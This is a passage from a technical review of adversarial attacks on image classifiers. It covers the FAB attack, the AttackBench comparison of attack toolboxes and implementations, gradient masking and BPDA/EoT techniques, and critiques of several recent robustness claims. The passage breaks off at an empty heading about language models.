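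FAB has no step size. Like the DLR loss, it is unaffected by multiplying the logits by a constant, because the constant cancels out of its distance estimates. The paper tested this on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 90.2%. When the logits were divided by a million, PGD reduced it to 12.9% with a step of ε/10 and to 2.5% with a step of ε/2. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling.

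The larger comparison covers six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, each at five budgets. The table gives average robust accuracy over the 30 combinations; a lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 58.8% | 56.1% | not run |
| Carlini-Wagner | not run | 45.1% | not run |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 46.1% | 44.9% | 49.5% |
| FAB, 10 restarts | 46.2% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
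| FAB, 100 restarts | 45.5% | 35.6% | 29.5% |

FAB's advantage over PGD is small in L-infinity and large in L2 and L1. Part of the larger gap comes from an MNIST model trained for L-infinity robustness, where gradient masking weakened PGD, but FAB was still the best attack on most measures when that model was excluded. On a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes, PGD was stronger by 0.9 points in L-infinity and 1.5 points in L2, while FAB was stronger by 2.5 points in L1. DDN was not among the attacks compared.

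On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds to cover five budgets in L-infinity or L2. FAB covers all five in one run, which took 12,093 seconds with 100 restarts. For a single budget, PGD is faster, at about 6,400 seconds. FAB with ten restarts took 1,209 seconds, less than PGD with 100 restarts in either case.

FAB's computation also grows with the number of classes, because it needs the gradient of every logit. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the paper proposes a targeted version that uses only the boundary between the original class and one chosen class at a time, and counts any misclassification as a success. This version was almost always stronger than the standard one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but almost always weaker on MNIST.

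Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, separate the two tasks that FAB combines. Their boundary projection attack first reaches the boundary as quickly as possible, then moves along it to reduce the perturbation. They designed it for speed, partly because adversarial training needs fast attacks.

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the true minimum. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats every returned distance as an upper bound and combines several attacks by keeping the smallest distance found for each image. Some of the attacks received only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because running them longer rarely found a smaller perturbation.

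## Do attacks and toolboxes agree when they are compared fairly?

Most of the results so far come from papers that proposed a new attack and compared it with older ones. Each paper used its own models, software and limits on computation, so a new attack could score better because it made more queries or because the older attacks were poorly implemented. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to remove these differences. They ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on the same models, with the same limit on queries. The leading attacks scored within a few points of one another, but two implementations of the same attack could differ by more than 60 points.

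### The six toolboxes

Evaluators usually use code released by an attack's inventors or a version from a toolbox, a software library that collects many attacks. AttackBench took 82 implementations from six toolboxes and 20 from the inventors' own code, counting an attack separately for each norm.

| Toolbox | Implementations | Attacks include |
|---|---|---|
| AdvLib (Adversarial Library) | 31 | PGD, Auto-PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DDN, FMN, FAB, ALMA, PDPGD |
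| Foolbox | 20 | FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, DDN, FMN |
| ART (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) | 15 | FGSM, BIM, PGD, Auto-PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner |
| Torchattacks | 9 | FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD, FAB, Carlini-Wagner |
| DeepRobust | 4 | FGSM, PGD |
| CleverHans | 3 | FGSM, Carlini-Wagner |

Foolbox works with PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three frameworks for building neural networks. Torchattacks and DeepRobust are for PyTorch, and DeepRobust also contains defences.

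The toolboxes have different default settings, which many users never change. ART's Auto-PGD uses five random starts, while the original and AdvLib's version use one. The original's default loss is cross-entropy, while AdvLib's is DLR. Most versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack take 10,000 steps for each value of c. Only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a different ε for each image in a batch.

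The toolboxes also differ in how easily they run on recent software. *AttackBenchLib* (Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues) rebuilds AttackBench as a Python package that requires PyTorch 2.4 or later. It offers Foolbox, ART, Torchattacks and CleverHans as one optional bundle, which suggests that these four still work, but not that anyone still fixes their bugs. Users have to install AdvLib from GitHub because it is not on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages. DeepRobust is the most outdated, since it works only with Python 3.9, released in 2020, and needs an old version of the numerical library SciPy.

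### A cap of 2,000 queries

AttackBench allows each attack 2,000 queries per image, where each forward or backward pass counts as one query. An attack that makes one of each per step can therefore run for 1,000 steps. Capping the number of steps instead would favour attacks that restart, search over settings or compute several gradients per step.

AttackBench enforces the cap with a wrapper, software that passes inputs to the model and returns its outputs and gradients. The wrapper counts the queries for each image and saves the smallest successful perturbation. After 2,000 queries, it reports that the model classifies the image correctly and returns a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running without an error but makes no further progress. Cinà and colleagues chose this method to avoid editing any attack's code.

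Some implementations return their last perturbation, even when an earlier one was smaller. AttackBench saves the best result, so it measures how well an attack searches. A user who calls such an implementation directly may get a worse result than its AttackBench score suggests.

AttackBench ranks attacks by the size of their perturbations, so a fixed-budget attack needs a search for the smallest ε at which it succeeds. The search makes ten runs, each with a tenth of the queries, or about 100 steps. Under L-infinity, it starts at ε = 1/255, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success. Once it has seen both, it bisects the interval between them. Suppose the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 8.3/255 and the attack succeeds whenever ε is at least that large. The attack fails at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and succeeds at 16/255. The remaining five runs narrow the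 interval to between 8.25/255 and 8.5/255.

### The optimality score

The score compares each attack's robustness curve with that of an imaginary best attack, which has the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. Let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the best attack reduces robust accuracy to zero. If ρ is the model's clean accuracy, the box of height ρ and width ε₀ contains the part of every curve that counts. The local optimality of attack a on one model is

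LO = (ρε₀ − Aₐ) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where Aₐ is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀ and A* is the area under the best attack's curve. An attack that matches the best perturbation on every image scores 1, and an attack that finds no new errors within ε₀ scores 0. The global optimality is the average of the local scores over all the models.

The area under a curve up to ε₀ is also the average perturbation size over all images, if images that the model already misclassifies count as 0, and failures and perturbations larger than ε₀ count as ε₀. This makes the score easy to work out by hand. Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and two attacks find these distances:

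| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Here ρ = 1 and ε₀ = 0.8, so A's distance of 0.9 counts as 0.8. The areas are 0.425 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.4 for the best attack. A scores 0.375/0.4 = 0.94 and B scores 0.35/0.4 = 0.88.

An attack's score depends on which other attacks are in the test. Suppose a third attack finds an error at distance 0.4 on image 4 and does no better than A and B on the other images. Then ε₀ falls to 0.5, the area for both A and B becomes 0.35, and the best attack's area becomes 0.3. A and B now both score 0.75, although neither has changed.

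The hardest image also strongly influences the scores because it sets ε₀. If both attacks needed a distance of 8 on image 4, A would score 0.996 and B 0.991, although they would still differ by the same amounts on the first three images. Two attacks can therefore have similar scores even when they differ substantially on typical images.

### Which attacks scored highest

Cinà and colleagues tested five models on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and four models on 5,000 ImageNet images. They ran all 102 implementations on CIFAR-10 but only 35 on ImageNet, after dropping some that had done poorly. This makes 102 × 5 + 35 × 4 = 650 experiments. Both the preprint and the published version report 815 without explaining the difference, but the discrepancy does not affect the scores.

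The table shows the five highest-scoring attacks for L2 and L-infinity, with global optimality as a percentage and run time in seconds.

| Rank | CIFAR-10, L2 | ImageNet, L2 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | ImageNet, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DDN, 92.9 (278 s) | DDN, 98.6 (336 s) | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6 (626 s) | Targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2 (359 s) |
| 2 | Auto-PGD, 92.9 (709 s) | Targeted Auto-PGD, 98.1 (325 s) | Auto-PGD, 97.5 (712 s) | PDPGD, 98.2 (409 s) |
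| 3 | Targeted Auto-PGD, 92.2 (642 s) | BIM, 97.3 (1,252 s) | BIM, 94.6 (692 s) | FMN, 98.2 (335 s) |
| 4 | PDGD, 91.7 (280 s) | FMN, 97.1 (363 s) | PGD, 93.2 (282 s) | BIM, 98.0 (1,294 s) |
| 5 | FMN, 90.8 (275 s) | Auto-PGD, 95.9 (334 s) | PDPGD, 90.8 (285 s) | Auto-PGD, 97.0 (334 s) |

Targeted Auto-PGD still has an untargeted goal, since any error counts as a success. PDGD is a primal-dual attack like PDPGD but without the proximal step.

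Auto-PGD is a fixed-budget attack, but with a search over ε it tied with DDN, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts ε at every step. 100 steps per budget were enough, so an evaluator who already has a good fixed-budget attack may not need a separate minimum-norm one.

Run times depend heavily on the software. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network under L-infinity, the original Auto-PGD took 712 seconds and AdvLib's version took 264, although AdvLib's made slightly more passes through the model. AdvLib can search over a different ε for each image in the same batch, which probably explains most of the difference. Its version scored only about one point lower (97.9 compared with 99.0).

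DDN, PDPGD, Auto-PGD and σ-zero are the best attacks only under certain norms, although *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) names them as consistently the best. DDN works only in L2, and σ-zero is an L0 attack. On CIFAR-10, PDPGD came first in L1 with a score of 93.2, but its L2 scores averaged only 76, and it scored 39.3 in L0, where σ-zero led with 98.4.

### How much the model matters

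Some version of Auto-PGD came first in L-infinity on all five CIFAR-10 models. In L2, the leading attack changed from model to model. The table gives local optimality for four L2 attacks: the strongest version of DDN, the original Auto-PGD, and AdvLib's versions of ALMA and FAB.

| CIFAR-10 model | DDN | Auto-PGD | ALMA | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.9 | 96.9 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
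| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 98.0 | 96.6 | 62.5 | 97.4 |
| Gradient obfuscation | 83.2 | 92.8 | 37.6 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 96.6 | 96.0 | 98.4 | 95.6 |
| Average | 92.9 | 92.9 | 76.0 | 75.4 |

The tie between DDN and Auto-PGD comes from two large differences that cancel out. DDN did much better on the certified model, Auto-PGD did much better on the model with obfuscated gradients, and the two attacks were within 1.4 points of each other on the other three models.

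FAB's low average comes from one model, whose gradient-obfuscation defence makes gradients misleading. FAB uses gradients to estimate the distance to the boundary, so this defence hurts it. It still found an error for 98.2% of the images, but at much larger distances than the other attacks. Without that model, FAB's average would be 94.0, second only to DDN. ALMA had the highest score of any L2 attack on the last model and tied for the highest on the first, but it did badly on two others.

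The average also weights every model equally, regardless of accuracy. The certified model classifies only about 39% of the clean images correctly, but it counts for a fifth of each CIFAR-10 score.

### One attack, several implementations

FGSM, the simplest attack, scored 62.9 under L-infinity in all five toolboxes that supplied it. Scores differ between toolboxes once an attack has a step size, a starting point or a stopping rule. The table gives CIFAR-10 scores for several implementations, averaged over the five models. A dash marks a combination that AttackBench did not include.

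| Attack | Original | AdvLib | Foolbox | ART | Torchattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | – | 93.2 | 91.2 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| PGD, L2 | – | 54.7 | 79.7 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| FMN, L-infinity | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.4 | – | – |
| FMN, L2 | 89.3 | 90.8 | 53.9 | – | – |
| BIM, L2 | – | – | 88.3 | 22.6 | – |
| Auto-PGD, L2 | 92.9 | 90.8 | – | 71.5 | failed |
| Auto-PGD, L1 | 90.9 | 80.8 | – | 25.6 | – |

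No toolbox was best throughout. AdvLib's PGD was the strongest in L-infinity and the weakest in L2. Foolbox's FMN matched the original in L-infinity but was about 35 points behind it in L2. A toolbox's attack that matches the original under one norm may therefore be unreliable under another.

A small option inside an attack can also change the ranking. AdvLib supplied two versions of DDN in L2. One scored 88.5 and the other, labelled "DDN-NQ", scored 92.9. With only the first version, DDN would have ranked fifth on CIFAR-10 instead of first. "NQ" probably stands for "no quantisation", meaning the attack does not round pixels to 256 levels. This would fit the earlier suspicion that rounding put DDN at a disadvantage on ImageNet.

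The biggest gap that Cinà and colleagues discuss is for Auto-PGD in L1, where the original scored 90.9 and ART's version scored 25.6. ART's version still found adversarial examples for 98.8% of the images when perturbations could be any size, so the problem would not have been visible from the success rate alone. They traced the gap to ART's default of five random starts. Five runs of 100 steps at a single ε take 1,000 queries, so the search can run out of queries after failing at two values of ε, before it has tried smaller perturbations.

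This explanation is probably incomplete, because ART's Auto-PGD scored 95.8 and 95.7 on two of the models in L2, where extra starts should also have used up the queries. Another possible cause is that ART's version lacks the changes for L1 that Croce and Hein published in 2021. The original code has a separate Auto-PGD algorithm with these changes. AttackBench lists the original and AdvLib's attacks under that algorithm's name, but lists ART's as ordinary Auto-PGD.

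The order of the implementations changes on ImageNet, where the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2 in L2 and 39.1 in L-infinity, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9 and 97.0. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib's version used DLR. The loss alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 60 points, because DDN also uses cross-entropy and came first on ImageNet in L2, and the original Auto-PGD scored slightly higher than AdvLib's on CIFAR-10. The L2 ranking for ImageNet also groups the two implementations as giving similar results, which contradicts the score of 36.2. The cause of the gap is still unclear.

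Some implementations also waste queries. Cinà and colleagues found that certain versions of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack use two backward passes to compute the gradients of two logits separately, then subtract them. Subtracting the logits first gives the same gradient with one backward pass. On the undefended network in L2, ART's Carlini-Wagner attack made 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes and scored 84.8, while Foolbox's made 780 of each and scored 95.8.

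### Crashes and silent failures

Cinà and colleagues announce five programming errors and describe three, all of which cause crashes:

- The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary, crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified after initialisation.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks fails if a batch contains a label equal to the number of classes, because the code then looks for an entry beyond the end of a list.
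- FMN in Foolbox crashes under L0 during the projection step, also by reaching beyond the end of a list.

Torchattacks' Auto-PGD failed without crashing or giving any other sign of a fault. In the main runs, with 128 CIFAR-10 images per batch, it made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, which is the share of images that the model already misclassified. When Cinà and colleagues ran the same attack on one image at a time, it scored 98.5 in L-infinity, about the same as the original. The fault must therefore be in how the code handles batches or how it interacts with the wrapper.

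This failure also exposes a problem with the published scores. An attack that finds no new errors should have a local optimality of 0, but Torchattacks' Auto-PGD is listed at between 56 and 71 on every model in L2 and L-infinity. One possible cause is that the software draws a straight line from clean accuracy to zero when an attack has no successes to plot. The area under that line is half the box, which would give scores in this range if the best attack's area were between about a tenth and three tenths of the box.

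The scores of other attacks that often fail may be too high for the same reason. For example, DeepRobust's L2 PGD attack scored 67.6 on the last CIFAR-10 model, although it succeeded on only 9.5% of images, including the 7.6% that the model already got wrong. The leading attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so this should barely change the top of the ranking.

On the project's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor warn that incorrect evaluations might have inflated results in published work. AttackBench shows this could easily happen but did not re-run any published evaluation. Counting the forward and backward passes on a few images before trusting an attack is a simple precaution that would have revealed the Torchattacks failure.

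### What do the strongest attacks have in common?

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient or apply a linear projection to it, so step length does not depend on how steep the loss is. Many also shrink the step during the run, and none of the first-ranked attacks uses a fixed step. Few of the top-ranked attacks use momentum or Adam.

The rankings fit well with normalisation, but they are weaker evidence for shrinking steps. BIM and PGD keep their step size fixed within each run, yet they came third and fourth in L-infinity on CIFAR-10, ahead of PDPGD, which Cinà and colleagues list as changing its step size. On ImageNet, BIM was within 1.3 points of first place in both L2 and L-infinity. The search over ε may partly make up for the fixed step. If an implementation sets its step as a fraction of ε, the step shrinks whenever the search moves to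 a smaller ε.

Many poor implementations have the same features, which further weakens the argument. The features may be useful, but they do not guarantee a strong attack. FGSM's sign step, for example, is a form of normalisation. ART's Auto-PGD has adaptive steps, yet in L1 it came last on two of the five CIFAR-10 models and second to last on a third. Foolbox's FMN follows the same design as AdvLib's but scored 37 points lower in L2.

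A proper test of the explanation would change one feature at a time in the same code. Croce and Hein came closer to this when they compared Auto-PGD with PGD. On average, Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy by one to two points more than PGD did. That difference is much smaller than the gaps between implementations in AttackBench, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

### How far the rankings apply

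AttackBench tested only untargeted attacks on image classifiers and used their default settings, except that it shortened the Carlini-Wagner attack to fit the query limit. A low score may therefore reflect poor defaults rather than a poor method. The query limit also gives a fixed-budget attack only about 100 steps at each ε, so an evaluator who wants robust accuracy at 8/255 alone, and can use all 2,000 queries there, might rank the attacks differently.

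Scores for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are not directly comparable because the best L2 attack combines 42 implementations for CIFAR-10 and nine for ImageNet. When fewer implementations are combined, each is more likely to have found the smallest perturbation itself, so its score tends to be higher. DDN's rise from 92.9 on CIFAR-10 to 98.6 on ImageNet therefore does not show that it works better on ImageNet.

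The team also had a stake in the outcome, since its members include inventors of DDN, FMN, ALMA and σ-zero, and two of them wrote AdvLib. The scoring formula treats every attack alike, and anyone can inspect the code, but the choice of models and query limit could favour attacks the team knows well. The limit of 2,000 queries matches the 1,000 steps used in several of the team's earlier papers. Independent tests with other limits and models would show how much these choices matter.

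No attack scored 100 under any norm on either dataset, so even the top-ranked attacks missed some smaller perturbations that other attacks found. Combining several attacks therefore gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than using the best one alone.

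## When an attack fails, is the model robust or the attack weak?

An attack may find no misclassified input in the ε-ball because none exists or because the search failed. The search can fail because large logits make the gradient vanish, the steps are too small to use the budget, or the toolbox code has bugs. The defence can also cause gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though misclassified inputs exist nearby. Such a model scores well under PGD but still fails against an attacker who finds those inputs another way.

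### Three ways to spoil a gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a formal certificate. The study calls masking that follows from a defence's design "obfuscated gradients", and distinguishes three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect. The usual cause is a non-differentiable operation, such as rounding the pixels, or numerical instability.
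- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that randomise the network or transform the input at random. The gradient from one run can differ greatly from the average over many runs.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that repeatedly feed a network's output back in as input, for example to clean an image. Backpropagation multiplies one factor per pass. After 100 passes, a factor of 0.5 shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻³⁰ of its size, and a factor of 2 enlarges it about 10³⁰ times.

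Seven of the nine defences relied on one of these effects. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model each paper had chosen. Accuracy fell to 0% for four defences and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. These figures leave out adversarial training, which three of the seven papers also proposed adding. In principle, the defence at 55% also has an accuracy of 0%, but imperfections in practice made the theoretically optimal attack fail.

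The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model kept 47% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, and the other kept 15% at 0.015.

### Restoring a usable gradient

For shattered gradients, the study introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the troublesome part with a similar function that has a useful derivative. If a defence g only cleans up the image, so that g(x) ≈ x, the simplest stand-in is the identity function:

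∇ₓf(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

If g rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, a pixel at 0.43 becomes 0.4. A tiny change to the pixel has no effect, so the exact derivative is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. If the loss rises with a slope of 5 in the rounded value, a stand-in that treats g's derivative as 1 gives the attacker a derivative of 5. The attacker then raises the pixel by 0.03 to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5, and the loss rises by 0.5.

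BPDA must use the replacement only on the backward pass. When the attackers used it on both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another, because it was targeting a different model, whose errors the real defence could undo. BPDA's gradients are approximate, so it often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

An attacker can overcome a defense's randomness with Expectation over Transformation (EoT), which draws several random transformations at each step, computes a gradient for each and follows the mean. This works because the gradient of an expected output equals the expected gradient. Suppose the slope for one pixel is +3 or −1 with equal probability. The average slope is +1, but a single draw has the wrong sign half the time. The mean of 20 draws has the wrong sign only 0.6% of the time, but each step takes 20 times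 as much computation.

When a defense cleans images with a long loop, the attacker can change variables to avoid differentiating through the loop. Suppose the loop moves every image to the nearest one that a generator h can produce. The attacker can then search over the generator's inputs z instead of over pixels. The loop leaves h(z) unchanged, so the attacker only needs to differentiate f(h(z)), where f is the classifier.

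### Signs that an attack is weak

Some results are impossible, or nearly so, if an attack is working properly. The first five checks below come from the same study. The last, a test of convergence, is standard in careful evaluations.

| What should happen | Why |
|---|---|
| Success reaches 100% when ε is large enough | An unlimited attacker can replace the image with one from another class |
| Success rises as ε grows | The larger ball contains the smaller one |
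| Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks | They use more gradients and can correct their course |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too |
| Random sampling finds no errors that the gradient attack misses | A guided search should do better than 100,000 or more blind guesses |
| Adding more steps eventually changes little | If it still helps, the search had not finished |

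An L-infinity budget of 0.5 is large enough for the first check. With pixels between 0 and 1, it lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic model must then give the same answer for all of them, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has equally many test images in each of its ten classes, cannot exceed 10%. Any higher accuracy reported at that budget is due to a failure of the attack.

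A failed check shows that the attack is weak, but not why. Rajhans and Khawarey's PGD, for instance, did worse than FGSM because its steps were too small, not because of gradient masking. Passing the checks doesn't prove that the model is robust. An attack stuck in one of the cycles that Doldo and colleagues observed, for example, passes the last check.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" (Carlini et al., 2019) recommends combining attacks image by image, so that a model counts as robust on an image only if every attack fails on it. Average success rates don't show whether two attacks succeed on different images.

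*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns such advice into six automatic tests of an attack run, each with a fix. The tests detect problems such as unavailable gradients, predictions that vary at random, and optimisation that stops too early. Another detects "silent success", where the attack passes through a misclassified point but returns a later one that the model classifies correctly. The fix is to save the best point on the path.

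### Why a fixed attack cannot settle the question

One successful attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack works. A researcher who keeps adjusting a defence until a standard attack fails may be selecting for that attack's failure rather than for robustness. Evaluators therefore also need adaptive attacks, designed for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works.

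A recent defence illustrates the selection problem. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small module that rescales a network's internal activations, using differentiable operations to avoid masking. The table shows robust accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, under 100-step PGD and under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks mentioned earlier.

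| Version | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the module | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| Trained with the module, switched off for the test | 48.87% | 46.72% |
| Module with linear scaling | 49.56% | 46.85% |
| Module with logarithmic scaling (final version) | 57.01% | 47.28% |

The final version gained 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Switching the module on at test time added 8.1 points under PGD and 0.6 under AutoAttack, so nearly all of its apparent test-time benefit came from making PGD less effective. Using logarithmic instead of linear scaling also looks important under PGD but almost irrelevant under AutoAttack. Training with the module seems to help a little, since most of the 3.0-point gain under AutoAttack remains when the module is off at test time.

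An adaptive attacker could compute gradients with the module off and test the perturbations with it on. This is BPDA with the identity function as the module's substitute in the backward pass. Gradient masking can occur even when every operation is differentiable, because a gradient can exist everywhere and still point away from inputs the model misclassifies.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, even though the defences' inventors had tried to evaluate them adaptively. One was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Slight changes to the input alter which activations are kept, so the loss becomes jagged and its local slope is a poor guide for an attack. An attacker can recover the broader trend by comparing the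 model's outputs at many nearby points.

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence, combines predictions from several layers of a network and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Attacks on it produced changes that looked to humans like the target class, which many researchers took as a sign of real robustness. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that much of this apparent robustness came from gradient masking, caused by the defence's randomness and the way it combined predictions. Standard adaptive techniques removed most of its claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

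### A claim from reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. For each image, the network picked a class, half the time uniformly at random and otherwise according to its own probabilities, and learned only when the pick was correct. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under 250 steps of L2 PGD at ε = 7, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training.

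The training method gives little reason to expect such a gap, since nothing in it obviously pushes errors further from the inputs. When the pick is correct, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With ten classes, a correct pick has probability 0.05 + 0.5p_y, where p_y is the network's probability for the true class. On average, the method multiplies the usual gradient by this probability, giving less weight to images with low p_y.

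The result also fails the black-box check, because an attacker without access to the model did far better than one with full access. Perturbations made on the ordinary network and transferred to the reinforcement-learning network reduced the latter's accuracy to 8.29%.

Comparing norms gives even stronger evidence. An L-infinity perturbation of size ε has an L2 norm of at most √3072 × ε on CIFAR-10, so each L-infinity ball in the table fits inside the L2 ball on the same row. A competent L2 attack should therefore reduce accuracy at least as much as the L-infinity attack does.

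| L-infinity budget (largest L2 norm) | Accuracy under L-infinity PGD | L2 budget | Accuracy under L2 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 (0.87) | 49.28% | 1.0 | 70.11% |
| 8/255 (1.74) | 15.76% | 2.0 | 69.05% |
| 16/255 (3.48) | 4.18% | 3.5 | 65.52% |

If both sets of results are for the same trained network, the L2 attack with a bound of 3.5 missed errors for at least 61% of test images. Zou and colleagues suggest that the advantage disappears under L-infinity because the sign step discards the gradient information that their training disrupts. That would explain why the L2 attack fails, but the errors are still inside the L2 ball.

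The L2 attack was also weak on undefended models. At ε = 7, which is 14 times the customary L2 budget, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy and a pretrained one kept 67.61%. Zou and colleagues attribute this to smoother representations in networks with residual connections. But perturbations transferred from an adversarially trained copy of the pretrained network reduced its accuracy to 58.02%, so the direct attack had again failed to find some adversarial examples that exist.

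Zou and colleagues found that successive PGD gradients had a cosine similarity of about −0.2 on the reinforcement-learning network, compared with 0.8 on the ordinary one. Gradients that keep reversing suggest that the attack was stepping back and forth over a peak, which a smaller or shrinking step might fix. They also blame small gradients, but L2 PGD divides each gradient by its length, so a small gradient does not shorten the step.

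Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy was 16.71% and the ordinary network's was 15.42%. The paper gives the budget for these runs as 7.0, the same as for PGD, but they probably used an L-infinity budget of about 7/255. The ordinary network was more accurate than under plain PGD, and the results for all four networks are within about two points of those for L-infinity PGD at 8/255. An L-infinity ball of radius 7/255 is well inside the L2 ball of radius 7, so the errors found in these runs are still evidence that the 55.77% figure is too high.

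Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their training leaves the errors in place and only makes them harder to find, but they present it as a useful layer of defence and recommend combining it with adversarial training. The combined model kept 38.49% accuracy under L-infinity PGD at 8/255, compared with 25.08% for adversarial training alone, and this gain may be real. But at the L2 budget of 7, the combined model kept 48.63% under direct attack and only 22.56% under transfer from the adversarially trained network, so its gradients are still misleading. A transfer test under L-infinity would help show how much of the 13-point gain is real.

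### A claim from oscillating networks

The second claim is harder to dismiss. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* describes a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulled towards agreement with its neighbours over several update steps. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then to classify. Its oscillators start in random states, so the evaluation used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, averaging gradients over 20 draws. Without adversarial training, the network reached 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 86.81% clean accuracy.

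The paper includes several standard checks. Square Attack, a black-box method that changes random square patches, left 81.81% accuracy, so it was weaker than the white-box attack, as expected. Under L-infinity PGD, accuracy fell from 79.80% with 10 steps to 77.90% with 20, 76.51% with 50 and 76.10% with 100. The paper interprets this steady fall as a sign of informative gradients. The fall is equally consistent with an attack settling at a poor local maximum, since doubling the steps from 50 to 100 lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

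The transfer test suggests that the white-box attack found a poor maximum of the loss. Perturbations made on a ResNet-50 reduced the oscillating network's accuracy to 70.59%, about 6 points below the 76.63% left by the white-box attack. In L2 at ε = 0.5, transfer reduced accuracy to 78.52%, while white-box PGD reduced it only to 82.11%. The paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce robust accuracy further, but it still presents 76.63% as its main result and claims a lead of 5.34 points over the best earlier randomised defence, at 71.29%. The transfer result falls below 71.29% and so removes that lead, although the earlier defence's figure is also only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

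Counting an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it would lower the figure again. The transfer attack caused errors on 16.2% of the test images and the white-box attack on 10.2%, excluding images the network already misclassified. If both tests used comparable networks, the combined robust accuracy would be between about 60% and 71%, depending on how many images both attacks changed to errors.

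The same test casts doubt on the benefit of the predictive training. The training raised accuracy under the white-box attack from 64.98% to 76.63%, but under the transfer attack only from 67.05% to 70.59%. Without the training, the white-box attack was stronger than the transfer attack, as expected, but with the training it was weaker. Much of the 11.65-point gain may therefore come from gradients that are less useful to the attacker.

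Other results suggest that the robustness is fragile or the measurement is unreliable. Changing each oscillator from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy to 92.06% and cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. The paper suggests that the extra dimensions let perturbations escape the oscillators' pull towards agreement. Alternatively, they may make the gradients usable. Running the transfer attack on both versions would help distinguish these explanations. Two runs with identical listed settings also had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, with no explanation of the difference.

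A version of the network with fixed starting states scored 76.81%, so randomness does not explain why the attack fails. An evaluator could easily run the full standard AutoAttack and longer targeted attacks on this version without averaging over random draws. Increasing ε until accuracy falls to zero would also help, since the paper reports no such test.

The oscillating network may still have some robustness. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 0.31% accuracy under the same white-box protocol, and no reported attack has brought the oscillating network below 70%. But the transfer attack was not designed for this network, and the defences at ICLR 2018 also looked strong until someone attacked them adaptively.

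### Can language models do this work?

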